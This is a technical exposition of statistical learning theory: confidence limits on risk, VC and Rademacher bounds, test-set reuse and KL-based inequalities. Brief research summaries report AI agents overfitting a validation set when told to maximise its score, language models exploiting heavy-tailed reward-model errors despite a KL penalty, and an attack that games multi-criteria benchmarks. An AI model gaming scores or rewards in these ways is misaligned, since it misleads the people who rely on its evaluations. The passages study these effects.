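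Bernstein's inequality uses the variance sigma² itself. Let X = R(h) − L be the amount by which a loss falls short of its mean, which is never more than 1. The function (exp(x) − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so for lambda > 0, exp(lambda X) is at most 1 + lambda X + X²(exp(lambda) − 1 − lambda). Taking averages gives

E[exp(lambda X)] ≤ exp(sigma²(exp(lambda) − 1 − lambda)).

For small lambda the exponent is about sigma² lambda²/2, where Hoeffding's lemma has lambda²/8, the same thing with sigma² set to 1/4. Chernoff's method then gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

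R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt(2 sigma² ln(1/delta)/n) + ln(1/delta)/(3n).

The last term allows for rare but large losses, which the variance alone does not capture. If we knew sigma was 0.03, the limit in the example would be 2.08%.

We seldom know sigma. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance V, and prove that

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt(2V ln(2/delta)/n) + 7 ln(2/delta)/(3(n − 1)).

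The proof shows that the square root of V is unlikely to fall far below sigma, and then applies Bernstein's inequality. Each step may fail with probability up to delta/2, which is why the bound contains ln(2/delta). The 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about sigma. The limit for the graded loss is 2.17%. For the 200 plain errors it is 2.47%, which is worse than the limit from the KL form.

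That last term makes the bound loose on small samples. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that when n is small enough, this term alone exceeds Hoeffding's entire margin, so the empirical Bernstein bound is looser even if every loss in the sample is identical. At delta = 0.05, this happens for test sets of up to about 50 cases. With 10,000 cases and right-or-wrong losses, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's whenever the error rate is below about 23%.

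### Limits from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use a betting game to find an upper limit on the risk. To test whether the risk could be as high as m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the losses will be lower than m. Before each test case the gambler picks a stake b between 0 and 1/(1 − m), and the loss L on that case multiplies the money by 1 + b(m − L). If the risk is m, this factor averages 1, so the expected final fortune is one unit. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then ends with 1/delta units or more with probability at most delta. We therefore reject m if the gambler ends with that much. The upper limit is the largest m we don't reject.

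The KL form is one such strategy, with the same stake throughout. In the example with 200 errors, with m = 2.362% and b = 0.157, each correct prediction adds 0.37% to the gambler's money and each error removes 15.3%. After 9,800 correct predictions and 200 errors, the gambler has 20 units, which equals 1/delta, so the limit is 2.36%.

The gambler can base each stake on all the losses seen so far, and so can learn the variance during play and stake more when the losses vary little. Because the variance is not estimated separately, there is no need to reserve part of delta for the chance that the estimate fails. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) describes the betting bound as a tight, implicit form of the empirical Bernstein inequality, just as the KL form is of Bernstein's inequality for right-or-wrong losses.

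The half-width of Maurer and Pontil's two-sided 95% interval, in units of sigma divided by the square root of n, approaches 2.96 as n grows. The closed-form interval of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas approaches 2.72, the same limit as Bernstein's inequality with a known variance. *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025) credits Waudby-Smith and Ramdas with the first proof that an empirical Bernstein bound is sharp in this sense. The normal-approximation interval has a half-width of 1.96 but no guarantee at finite n.

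Work in 2025 and 2026 aimed to close this last gap. In *STaR-Bets*, Voráček and Orabona (2025) observed that a gambler with a constant stake can reach 1/delta and then fall back below it, which wastes a rejection. Their gambler recalculates the stake each round from the number of rounds left and the factor by which the wealth must still grow, and stops on reaching the target. They prove that this never widens Hoeffding's interval, and in their experiments it clearly beat the earlier betting intervals. On 30 right-or-wrong losses it was slightly worse than a randomised form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the best possible for such data.

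Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, base each stake on how likely the best normal-theory test would be to reject a candidate mean m, given the data so far. The width of their interval provably converges to that of the interval based on the normal curve. Across nine distributions with a million observations, it was within 0.81% of that width.

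The main alternative to betting is a method that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 and that Vlassis and Thomas proved valid only in 2026. It adds one imaginary test case with the worst possible loss, 1, and gives all n + 1 cases random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of the weighted average. For right-or-wrong losses this is exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) prove that this interval too shrinks to the width of the normal one, and they found it the shortest in all their comparisons.

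| Method | 200 errors in 10,000 | Graded loss, mean 0.02, standard deviation 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, variance 1/4 | 4.24% | 4.24% |
| Hoeffding | 3.22% | 3.22% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.47% | 2.17% |
| Bernstein, with variance R(1 − R) or known | 2.38% | 2.08% |
| Chernoff, KL form | 2.36% | 2.36% |
| Bentkus | 2.31% | 2.31% |
| Gaffke (Clopper–Pearson for plain errors) | 2.25% | 2.06% |

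For counts of errors, then, there is little reason to use anything except Clopper–Pearson. For graded losses, the best choice is less clear. The comparisons by Ming and colleagues included the intervals of Voráček and Orabona but not those of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, who report mixed results against Gaffke's method. On six of their nine distributions, Gaffke's interval was often narrower at small n and almost the same width at large n. On the other three, which had low variance, their own interval was generally narrower. A version of their interval with a random rejection threshold outperformed Gaffke's in most settings, but two auditors with the same data could then report different limits, which is awkward in a certificate.

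The betting method also works without independence, provided each loss has mean R(h) given the earlier ones, while the proof for Gaffke's interval requires independent losses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give limits that hold at all sample sizes at once, so a tester can watch the results come in and stop at any time. These limits are wider than those for a sample size fixed in advance.

Closed formulas rarely give the tightest limits, but theorists still need them. Bernstein's inequality shows how the margin depends on n, delta and the variance, and theorists can use it as a step in a proof. A limit found by numerical search is much harder to use in a proof.

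### The cost in data

The guarantee requires test records that are kept out of training. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, put the usual share at 10 to 35% of the records. Someone with 50,000 labelled records who reserves 10,000 trains on 40,000, and the predictor will usually be somewhat worse than one trained on all 50,000. Reserving fewer makes the guarantee weaker. At the same error rate of 2%, the exact limit is 2.25% with 10,000 test cases, 2.9% with 1,000 and 6.2% with 100.

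Setting aside labelled data for testing is a small loss when labels are plentiful, but a larger one when each label needs an expert. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, raise this problem for language models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe, where labelled examples can be scarce. They also object that a test-set bound depends only on the test result and the sample size, so it doesn't explain why one predictor generalises and another does not. The objection is fair on theoretical grounds, but the bound is still valid.

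Developers often retrain on all 50,000 records after the test to make use of the held-out data. The new predictor is probably better, but the guarantee does not cover it because it is not the predictor that was tested. Cross-validation uses every record for both training and testing by rotating the test role among several parts of the data, but Langford knew of only weak general guarantees for some of its variants. The guarantee also assumes that the test set was used for only one predictor. A developer who tries many predictors on it and keeps the best is training on the test data.

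## Why does the guarantee break when the predictor is chosen from the same data?

A program can score perfectly on its training data without having learned anything. Suppose it stores all 10,000 training records, returns the stored label for any patient among them and answers "healthy" for everyone else. If half the population has the disease and no two patients share the same marker values, this program has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of 50%. Hoeffding's inequality would put its population risk at 1.22% or less if it applied to a predictor chosen using the same data that measures its empirical risk.

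### The step that fails

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of exp(−lambda(L_i − R(h))) by exp(lambda²/8) only if L_i has mean R(h). For the memorising predictor, every L_i is 0 while R(h) is 1/2. The average is therefore exp(lambda/2), and Chernoff's bound on the probability of a gap of at least t becomes exp(lambda n(1/2 − t)), which is at least 1 for every t up to 1/2.

Chernoff's method also needs independent losses, and choosing a predictor from the data usually makes them dependent. Suppose a learner sees three records from the same balanced population and picks whichever of "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy" makes fewer errors on them. The chosen predictor errs on at most one record, so an error on the first rules out errors on the other two. Its empirical risk averages 1/4, although both candidates have a population risk of 1/2. Once we know which predictor the learner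 returned, the records are no longer a random sample, because the learner chose that predictor for doing well on them.

The size of the gap depends on how much choice the learner had. With 10,000 records, choosing between these two candidates produces an average gap of only 0.4 points. The memorising predictor is chosen from 2^10,000 ways to label the records, and its gap is 50 points.

### Paying for the number of candidates

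Suppose the learner must choose from a list of K predictors that someone wrote down before the sample arrived. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them separately, and we can run it with a failure probability of delta/K. By the union bound, the probability that any of the K statements fails is at most delta. So with probability at least 1 − delta, every predictor on the list satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt(ln(K/delta)/(2n)).

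The learned predictor is on the list, so the statement covers it, whatever procedure the learner used to choose it from the data. Theorists call it uniform convergence when empirical and population risk are close for every predictor in the class at once.

The margin depends on the number of candidate predictors only through a logarithm. With n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, it is 1.2 percentage points for one predictor, 2.2 for a thousand, 2.9 for a million and 10.8 for 10^100.

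The union bound is close to the truth when the candidates' errors are unrelated. If 1,000 predictors guess balanced labels at random, the best of them beats 50% accuracy by at least 1.9 points in one sample out of twenty, and the union bound gives 2.2 points. When candidates make nearly the same errors, the samples that make them look better than they are overlap, so adding the probabilities overstates the risk.

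Nothing requires us to split delta equally. Let P(h) be non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, again chosen before the sample arrives, and allow predictor h a failure probability of delta · P(h). The total is still at most delta, and the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta))/(2n)).

Equal weights of 1/K give the earlier formula. Unequal weights make the bound tighter for the predictors we expected to do well and looser for the others.

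One natural source of weights is a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If a codeword of b bits gets weight 2^(−b), the weights add up to at most 1. For a predictor described in b bits, ln(1/weight) is then b · ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. With n = 10,000, a predictor described in 1,000 bits gets a margin of 18.7 percentage points. Beyond about 28,850 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, the margin exceeds 100 points and the bound is vacuous. A network with a million 32-bit parameters takes 32 million bits to write out directly, so a useful guarantee of this kind needs a far shorter description of it. The code must be fixed before the data are seen, because otherwise we could assign the one-bit codeword to whatever predictor the training produced.

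Predictors with no training errors get a tighter limit here, as they did on a test set. If we set (1 − p)^n, the probability of making no training errors, equal to delta · 2^(−b), the limit on the risk of the 1,000-bit predictor falls from 18.7% to 6.7%. The memorising predictor's description must contain 10,000 labels at one bit each, even if we ignore the bits needed to store the patients' markers. For b = 10,000, the same formula limits the risk to 50.0%, which equals the predictor's population risk.

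### Infinitely many candidates

A rule that calls a patient ill when one marker exceeds a threshold c gives a different predictor for every real number c, so the number of predictors K is infinite. Weighting the predictors does not help, because weights that add up to 1 can be positive for only countably many thresholds.

Still, the rule can give only 10,001 different sets of answers on 10,000 records, since thresholds between the same two neighbouring marker values give identical answers. We can't apply the union bound directly to these 10,001 sets, because they depend on the sample, and two thresholds that agree on the sample may have different population risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem in their 1971 paper by introducing an imaginary second sample.

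Suppose the population risk of some predictor in the class exceeds its empirical risk by more than eps, and we draw n fresh records. The predictor was chosen without using these records, so Chebyshev's inequality applies to its error rate on them. If n·eps² is at least 2, then with probability at least 1/2 this error rate is no more than eps/2 below the population risk, and therefore differs from the error rate on the original sample by more than eps/2. Hence the probability of a gap above eps somewhere in the class is at most twice the probability that some predictor's error rates on the two samples differ by more than eps/2.

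The population risk has now dropped out, and the quantity left to bound depends only on the 2n records. We pair each old record with a new one and flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. Since all the records are drawn independently from the same distribution, the swaps leave every probability unchanged. We can therefore hold the 2n records fixed and treat only the coins as random. The class produces a finite number of error patterns on these records, and the patterns don't depend on the coins, so the union bound applies again. For a single pattern, the difference between the error rates on the two sets of n records is an average of n independent terms between −1 and 1 with mean zero, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it exceeds eps/2 to exp(−n·eps²/8).

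The growth function S(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on m points. Putting the pieces together,

P(some h in the class has R(h) − R_emp(h) > eps) ≤ 2 · S(2n) · exp(−n·eps²/8).

The bound is useful if S(2n) grows much more slowly than an exponential. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in all 2^d ways. A threshold rule can label one point both ways, but it can't call the lower of two points ill and the higher one healthy, so its VC dimension is 1. The growth function doubles with each point up to d. For m points beyond that, a theorem that Sauer and Shelah each published in 1972 limits it to at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m. The logarithm of S(2n) therefore grows no faster than about d·ln n, and for any finite d the margin goes to zero as n increases.

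When the VC dimension d is infinite, no guarantee can hold for all distributions. For any sample size n, there are 2n points that the class can label in every possible way. If those points are given random labels and the data are drawn uniformly from them, the learner sees at most n of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest. Its risk therefore averages at least 1/4, although some predictor in the class has a risk of 0. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) describes finite VC dimension as the exact criterion for learning binary classification without assumptions about the distribution.

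### Rademacher complexity

The VC bound counts labellings in the worst case over all sets of points, while a later approach uses the distribution of the data at hand. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far G, the largest value of R(h) − R_emp(h) over the class, can exceed its mean, so this approach only needs to bound the mean.

The second sample does this as well. R(h) is the average of the empirical risk on a fresh sample, and the largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values. So E[G] is at most the mean of the largest difference between the two empirical risks. Random swaps within pairs multiply each term of that difference by a random sign s_i, equally likely to be +1 or −1. Splitting the difference into its two halves, which have the same distribution, gives E[G] ≤ 2·Rad, where

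Rad = E[the largest value over h of (1/n)(s_1·L_1(h) + ... + s_n·L_n(h))].

This is the Rademacher complexity of the class, and the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − delta, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + 2·Rad + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)).

The Rademacher complexity, Rad, measures how well the losses in a class can line up with random signs. For a single predictor it is 0, and we recover the margin of 1.22 points. A class that can produce any pattern of errors can place them exactly where the signs are positive, so Rad is about 1/2 and the bound is vacuous. Predictors that memorise the data belong to such a class.

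We can bound Rad by counting error patterns again. The largest of K sub-Gaussian quantities with variance factor v has a mean of at most sqrt(2v·ln K). Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves Rad unchanged and gives v = 1/(4n). The table compares the resulting margins with those from the second-sample argument alone, for n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05.

| Class of predictors | VC dimension | Second-sample bound | Rademacher bound, by counting patterns |
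|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one marker | 1 | 10.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Straight line through two markers | 3 | 16.3 points | 8.6 points |
| Linear rule on 100 markers | 101 | 71.5 points | 34.8 points |

Counting still makes the margin much wider than necessary. For thresholds, we can calculate Rad almost exactly, because the best alignment with random signs is the highest point of a random walk, and this gives a margin of 2.8 points instead of 5.5. The union bound is loose because it treats each threshold as a separate risk, even though neighbouring thresholds disagree on only a handful of records and so have nearly equal gaps. Chaining, a method due to Richard Dudley, corrects this by grouping similar predictors at finer and finer scales and bounding only the small differences between one scale and the next.

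Other classes can be bounded without counting predictors. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) covers linear scores whose weight vector has length at most W, on n inputs of length at most X. The weight vector that lines up best with the random signs points along the signed sum of the inputs. The cross terms cancel in the average squared length of that sum, so the complexity is at most XW/sqrt(n). This bound does not depend on the number of features, so a linear rule on a million markers can have a useful guarantee if its weights are small.

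Even an exact value of Rad gives a margin that shrinks no faster than 1/sqrt(n), because G ranges over the whole class, including poor predictors that no sensible learner would return. Localised bounds cover only predictors near the best one, f*. In least-squares regression, a predictor's excess risk (its risk minus that of f*) is typically at least r², where r is its distance from f*. For a class with d parameters, the difference between the two predictors' empirical risks randomly fluctuates by only about r·sqrt(d/n). A learned predictor at distance r must therefore have r² no larger than about r·sqrt(d/n), so r is at most about sqrt(d/n) and the excess risk is about d/n. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, that is 0.01, compared with 0.1 from the cruder argument, ignoring constants. The localised argument requires predictors with nearly optimal risk to be close to f*, which can fail when a problem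 has several very different good solutions.

### One test set, many submissions

The same reasoning applies to a test set that a developer uses more than once. If the developer writes k predictors before seeing any score, the union bound covers them all with a margin of sqrt(ln(k/delta)/(2n)), which is 2.2 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 test records. This margin is no longer guaranteed if earlier scores influence later submissions.

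An analyst can inflate a test score by submitting 1,000 predictors that guess balanced labels at random, reversing the answers of every one that scores below 50%, and then submitting the majority vote of all 1,000. After the reversals, the predictors agree with the test labels on average about 0.4 points more often than chance. The majority vote scores about 60% on the test set, but its true accuracy is 50%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) puts the bias from strategies like this at up to the order of sqrt(k/n), compared with sqrt(ln k/n) for submissions fixed in advance.

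A counting argument gives the matching upper bound. An error rate on n records can take n + 1 values, so a developer with a deterministic strategy can reach at most (n + 1)^(k−1) different predictors after k − 1 scores. The union bound over all of them gives a margin of 21 points for 100 submissions, compared with 1.9 points for 100 predictors fixed in advance. The list of scores describes the final predictor, and each score adds about 13 bits to the description.

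A test-set owner can therefore protect the guarantee by revealing less. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues add random noise to each answer, which reduces the number of records needed for m adaptive questions from roughly m to roughly sqrt(m). The Ladder leaderboard reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. For that narrower task, it needs a test set no larger than non-adaptive use would require.

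Overfitting in practice has been much milder than under the attack. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle competitions, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data and a hidden part decides the winner. In the accuracy competitions, the two scores usually agreed to within a percentage point, even among the top submissions. The exceptions had obvious defects, such as a visible part with only 90 records. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points, but the models ranked in much the same order, and a change in the images explains the drop better than overfitting does. CIFAR-10 showed no more overfitting than ImageNet, although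 it takes little compute to experiment with and has probably been used for far more tuning.

Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to the similarity of the models. Pairs among 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A test sample that misrepresents one model's accuracy is likely to misrepresent a similar model's too, and accounting for this quadruples the number of models that a tester can safely evaluate. Even without this adjustment, the union bound allows about 257,000 models to be evaluated on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to within one percentage point, provided nobody uses the scores to design later models.

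Another explanation is that successful changes to a model take few words to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that develop models by trial and error. In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each attempt improved on its best so far. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh, and a union bound over them gives a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 validation records. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores. In another experiment, a fresh agent with no access to the validation data had to reproduce a model from a 32-token summary, and it matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints overfitted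 badly, and none of those gains remained in models rebuilt from a 128-token summary. The union bound assumes that the language model behind the agent did not memorise the validation data during its own training, because the count of histories does not include information gained that way.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation by training 36,000 models. For each of 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of the 40 cases the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the top model never changed. This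 is reassuring about the common habit of tuning on the test set, but it isn't evidence about adaptive reuse, because random search ignores earlier scores. It is equivalent to fixing 30 predictors in advance, and the union bound also predicts a small effect in that case.

The most worrying recent result concerns benchmarks with several criteria. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that the Ladder works because few submissions can become the new best. If users may choose how to weight speed, safety and accuracy, many more submissions are best under some weighting, and each reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the necessary test-set size grows like ln k for a fixed number of criteria, but like sqrt(k) once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of ln k. They then attacked four language-model benchmarks, each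 with five to ten tasks, by submitting up to 32,768 random rules for sending a prompt to one of two models. The attacker saw only the task scores of submissions that no earlier one had beaten on every task. In 95% of trials, the attacker came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data. This fell to 49% when the feedback was limited to new records in a single overall score. Nobody knows how often honest development comes near such an attack. I would not assume that benchmarks with several criteria are as reliable as single-score leaderboards have been, especially where sales depend on the ranking.

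### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Researchers had already verified guarantees for finite classes and threshold rules in such systems. In work that first appeared in 2025, Sonoda and colleagues verified the whole Rademacher argument in Lean, from McDiarmid's inequality and the random signs to the final bound. Their version is two-sided and allows losses between −b and b, so its confidence term for b = 1 is sqrt(2·ln(1/delta)/n), twice the one above. They also verified the bounds for linear predictors and a form of Dudley's chaining bound.

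Most of the difficulty came from conditions that textbooks pass over. The proof uses the probability that at least one predictor in the class has a large gap. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, and a union of uncountably many measurable sets may not be measurable. Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes, then extended it to classes with a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member, assuming that the loss on each record varies continuously with the predictor's parameters. The population risk must also vary continuously, and they could not find the conditions for this collected in any standard text. The extended theorem does not cover the 0-or-1 loss of a threshold rule, which jumps as the threshold crosses a record, but the countable version does if we allow only rational thresholds.

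Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, went on to formalise the localised theory in about 30,000 lines of Lean. They verified Dudley's bound for general sub-Gaussian processes and the fast rates for least-squares regression. They report that textbook proofs often confuse statements that hold everywhere with statements that hold with probability 1, and skip the approximation arguments that extend a result from smooth functions to all the functions it is meant to cover. People planned the proofs and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote them, over about 500 hours of supervised work.

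Gupta used Lean to find out how much measurability the second-sample argument needs. Earlier work had required the largest gap between the two samples to be a Borel measurable function. Gupta proved that it is enough for the set of bad sample pairs to differ from a Borel set only by a set of probability zero, and that every class with a reasonable parametrisation meets this weaker condition.

Some condition is necessary, though. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a learner that always fits its training data perfectly but still fails to learn. An earlier example depended on the continuum hypothesis, an extra assumption about infinite sets, but the new one uses only the standard axioms of mathematics. This problem cannot arise in software, because a computer can store only countably many predictors.

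## Why does an average under another distribution need a bound on the tails?

One way to handle a predictor that depends on the data is to count the predictors the learner could have chosen. Another is to compare the distribution that training produces with one where concentration inequalities apply because the predictor is independent of the sample. This comparison is a general problem in probability, and it is easier to follow without reference to learning.

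Let P and Q be two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes, let P(A) be the probability of the event A under P, and let f assign a number to each outcome. We can compute averages under P, but we need E_Q[f], the average of f under Q. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a trial that gives flu patients one of two treatments at random. P is the distribution of outcomes in the trial, and Q is the distribution under a proposed rule for prescribing the treatments.

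Let w = Q/P be the density ratio, the factor by which each outcome is likelier under Q than under P. If we know w, we can write the average under Q exactly as an average under P, E_Q[f] = E_P[w f]. For example, if P is a trial that splits patients evenly between two treatments and Q is a rule that gives the first treatment to 90% of them, w is 1.8 for patients on the first treatment and 0.2 for the rest. But w is often unknown, or so uneven that no reasonable sample from P could estimate E_P[w f]. We may then have only a single number for how far Q is from P, such as the KL divergence KL(Q,P), and must use it to bound the difference between the two averages.

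### A small divergence with a large effect

Suppose an event A has probability one in a million under P and 1% under Q, and that Q otherwise has the same proportions as P, both inside A and outside it. Let f be 10,000 on A and 0 elsewhere. The density ratio is 10,000 on A and about 0.99 off it, so

KL(Q,P) = 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.082 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This is a small divergence. Shifting a normal curve sideways by 0.4 of its standard deviation produces the same value. Yet the average of f is 0.01 under P and 100 under Q.

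The KL divergence stays low because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making A 10,000 times likelier under Q than under P adds only 9.2 to the log ratio, and the divergence multiplies this by Q's 1% probability of A. The average of f under Q multiplies the same 1% by f's full value of 10,000. Data from P would probably not reveal this, since a sample of 10,000 draws misses A altogether with probability 99%.

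If f is unbounded, its averages under P and Q can differ by any amount, even when the KL divergence of Q from P is close to zero. Let f exceed t with probability 1/t² under P, for every t ≥ 1, so that its average is 2. For a large t, let Q be P with a total probability of 1/√t moved onto the outcomes where f exceeds t. As t grows, the divergence tends to zero while the average of f under Q goes to infinity. For t = 10^8, the divergence is 0.0027 and the average is at least 10,000. For t = 10^12, the divergence is 0.00004 and the average is at least a million.

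For example, developers often train a language model to score well on a learned reward function, and penalise its KL divergence from the original model so that it cannot drift far enough to exploit the reward function's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the penalty cannot prevent this exploitation when the errors are heavy-tailed, because some models then score very high with almost no divergence and without being any better. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty can work.

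### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

To rule out such cases, we need to limit how much f can gain from rare outcomes. The exponential moment does this. For every lambda > 0,

E_Q[f] ≤ (KL(Q,P) + ln E_P[exp(lambda f)])/lambda.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) traces the result to Solomon Kullback for finite sets of outcomes and to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in general. Donsker and Varadhan's version is for bounded f, but the inequality holds whenever the exponential moment is finite, and it is trivially true when the moment is infinite.

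The proof uses the tilting that also appears in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. Let Z = E_P[exp(lambda f)], and let T be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome under P by exp(lambda f)/Z. Split the log ratio of Q to P into two steps:

ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/T) + ln(T/P) = ln(Q/T) + lambda f − ln Z.

Averaging under Q gives

KL(Q,P) = KL(Q,T) + lambda · E_Q[f] − ln Z.

KL(Q,T) is the average under Q of −ln(T/Q). Since −ln x ≥ 1 − x and the average of T/Q under Q is at most 1, KL(Q,T) is never negative. Dropping it from the right-hand side and rearranging gives the inequality.

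The term we dropped is zero exactly when Q = T, so the inequality is an equality when Q is P reweighted by exp(lambda f). In the rare-event example, f takes only two values, so this reweighting multiplies the odds of A by exp(10,000 · lambda). Q multiplies those odds by 10,101, so it has this form with lambda = ln(10,101)/10,000 = 0.000922. The logarithm of the exponential moment is then 0.010, and the bound is (0.082 + 0.010)/0.000922 = 100, which is the true average of f under Q.

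Other values of lambda give valid but looser bounds. At 0.0005 the exponential moment adds little, but dividing the divergence by a smaller lambda raises the bound to 165. At 0.002 the factor exp(lambda f) reaches 485 million on A, which outweighs the event's rarity, and the bound is 3,134. Increasing lambda shrinks the divergence term but increases the tail term, and the best lambda balances the two.

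### Where concentration enters

In the inequality, the divergence does not involve f, and the exponential moment does not involve Q. A single bound on the exponential moment under P therefore covers every Q at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

Such bounds are what the earlier inequalities provide. Let K(lambda) = ln E_P[exp(lambda(f − E_P[f]))] be the logarithm of the exponential moment of f after subtracting its mean. If f is sub-Gaussian under P with variance factor v, then K(lambda) ≤ v·lambda²/2. The best choice of lambda is then sqrt(2·KL(Q,P)/v), and

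E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ sqrt(2v · KL(Q,P)).

For f between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives v = 1/4 and the right-hand side is sqrt(KL(Q,P)/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality.

Concentration tightens the bound when f is an average of many independent terms. Let P describe 10,000 flips of a fair coin and let f be the fraction of heads, so that v = 1/40,000. Any Q with a divergence of 1 nat from P can raise the expected fraction of heads by at most sqrt(1/20,000), or 0.71 percentage points, even if the flips are dependent under Q. Independent coins that land heads 50.71% of the time nearly attain this bound, since their divergence from fair coins is about 1 nat. If we used only the fact that f lies between 0 and 1, the bound for the same divergence would be 71 percentage points.

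Sub-Gaussian tails are sufficient, but the inequality also works with somewhat heavier ones. If f has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under P, its exponential moment is 1/(1 − lambda) for lambda < 1 and infinite for lambda ≥ 1. Let Q be the exponential distribution with mean 2, whose divergence from P is 0.307. At lambda = 1/2 the bound is (0.307 + 0.693)/0.5 = 2, which is again the exact mean under Q.

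Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, show that no argument that measures distance by KL can do without exponential moments. The smallest divergence at which the average of f can rise by r is the largest value, over lambda, of lambda·r − K(lambda), except possibly when r is at the edge of the attainable range. This is the bound that the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives with the best lambda, so K determines how much the average can rise at a given divergence. When the exponential moment is infinite for every positive lambda, the formula gives a smallest divergence of zero for every rise, as in the power-law example.

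They also prove a converse for the sub-Gaussian case. For every Q, the average changes by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, in either direction, if and only if K grows at most quadratically. So assuming sub-Gaussian tails is equivalent to assuming this form of bound.

In learning theory, f is usually the generalisation gap or a function of it, and the exponential moment involves an average of n losses. Alquier points out that the standard proofs assume bounded losses and independent records only to bound this moment, so any other way of bounding it would also work. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies the inequality to distributions over predictors, and mutual information bounds apply it to the joint distribution of sample and predictor.

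### Weaker tails need stronger divergences

Many quantities have a finite variance but no finite exponential moment. We can still bound their average under Q if we measure the distance from P in a way that is more sensitive to large density ratios. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under P. Since w − 1 averages to zero under P,

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = E_P[(w − 1)(f − E_P[f])] ≤ sqrt(chi²(Q,P) · Var_P(f)),

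where Var_P(f) is the variance of f under P. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the root of the product of the average squares. Statisticians know the result as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality.

In the rare-event example the chi-squared divergence is 99.98 and the variance of f is just under 100, so the average can rise by at most 99.99, and it rises by exactly that much. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality whenever w − 1 is proportional to f − E_P[f], as it is here because both take only two values. The difference between the distributions seemed negligible in nats but is large in chi-squared divergence, because squaring the ratio of 10,000 offsets the rarity of the event.

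Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers, covers the cases between and beyond. If p and a are greater than 1 and 1/p + 1/a = 1, then

E_Q[f] − E_P[f] ≤ (E_P[|w − 1|^a])^(1/a) · (E_P[|f − E_P[f]|^p])^(1/p).

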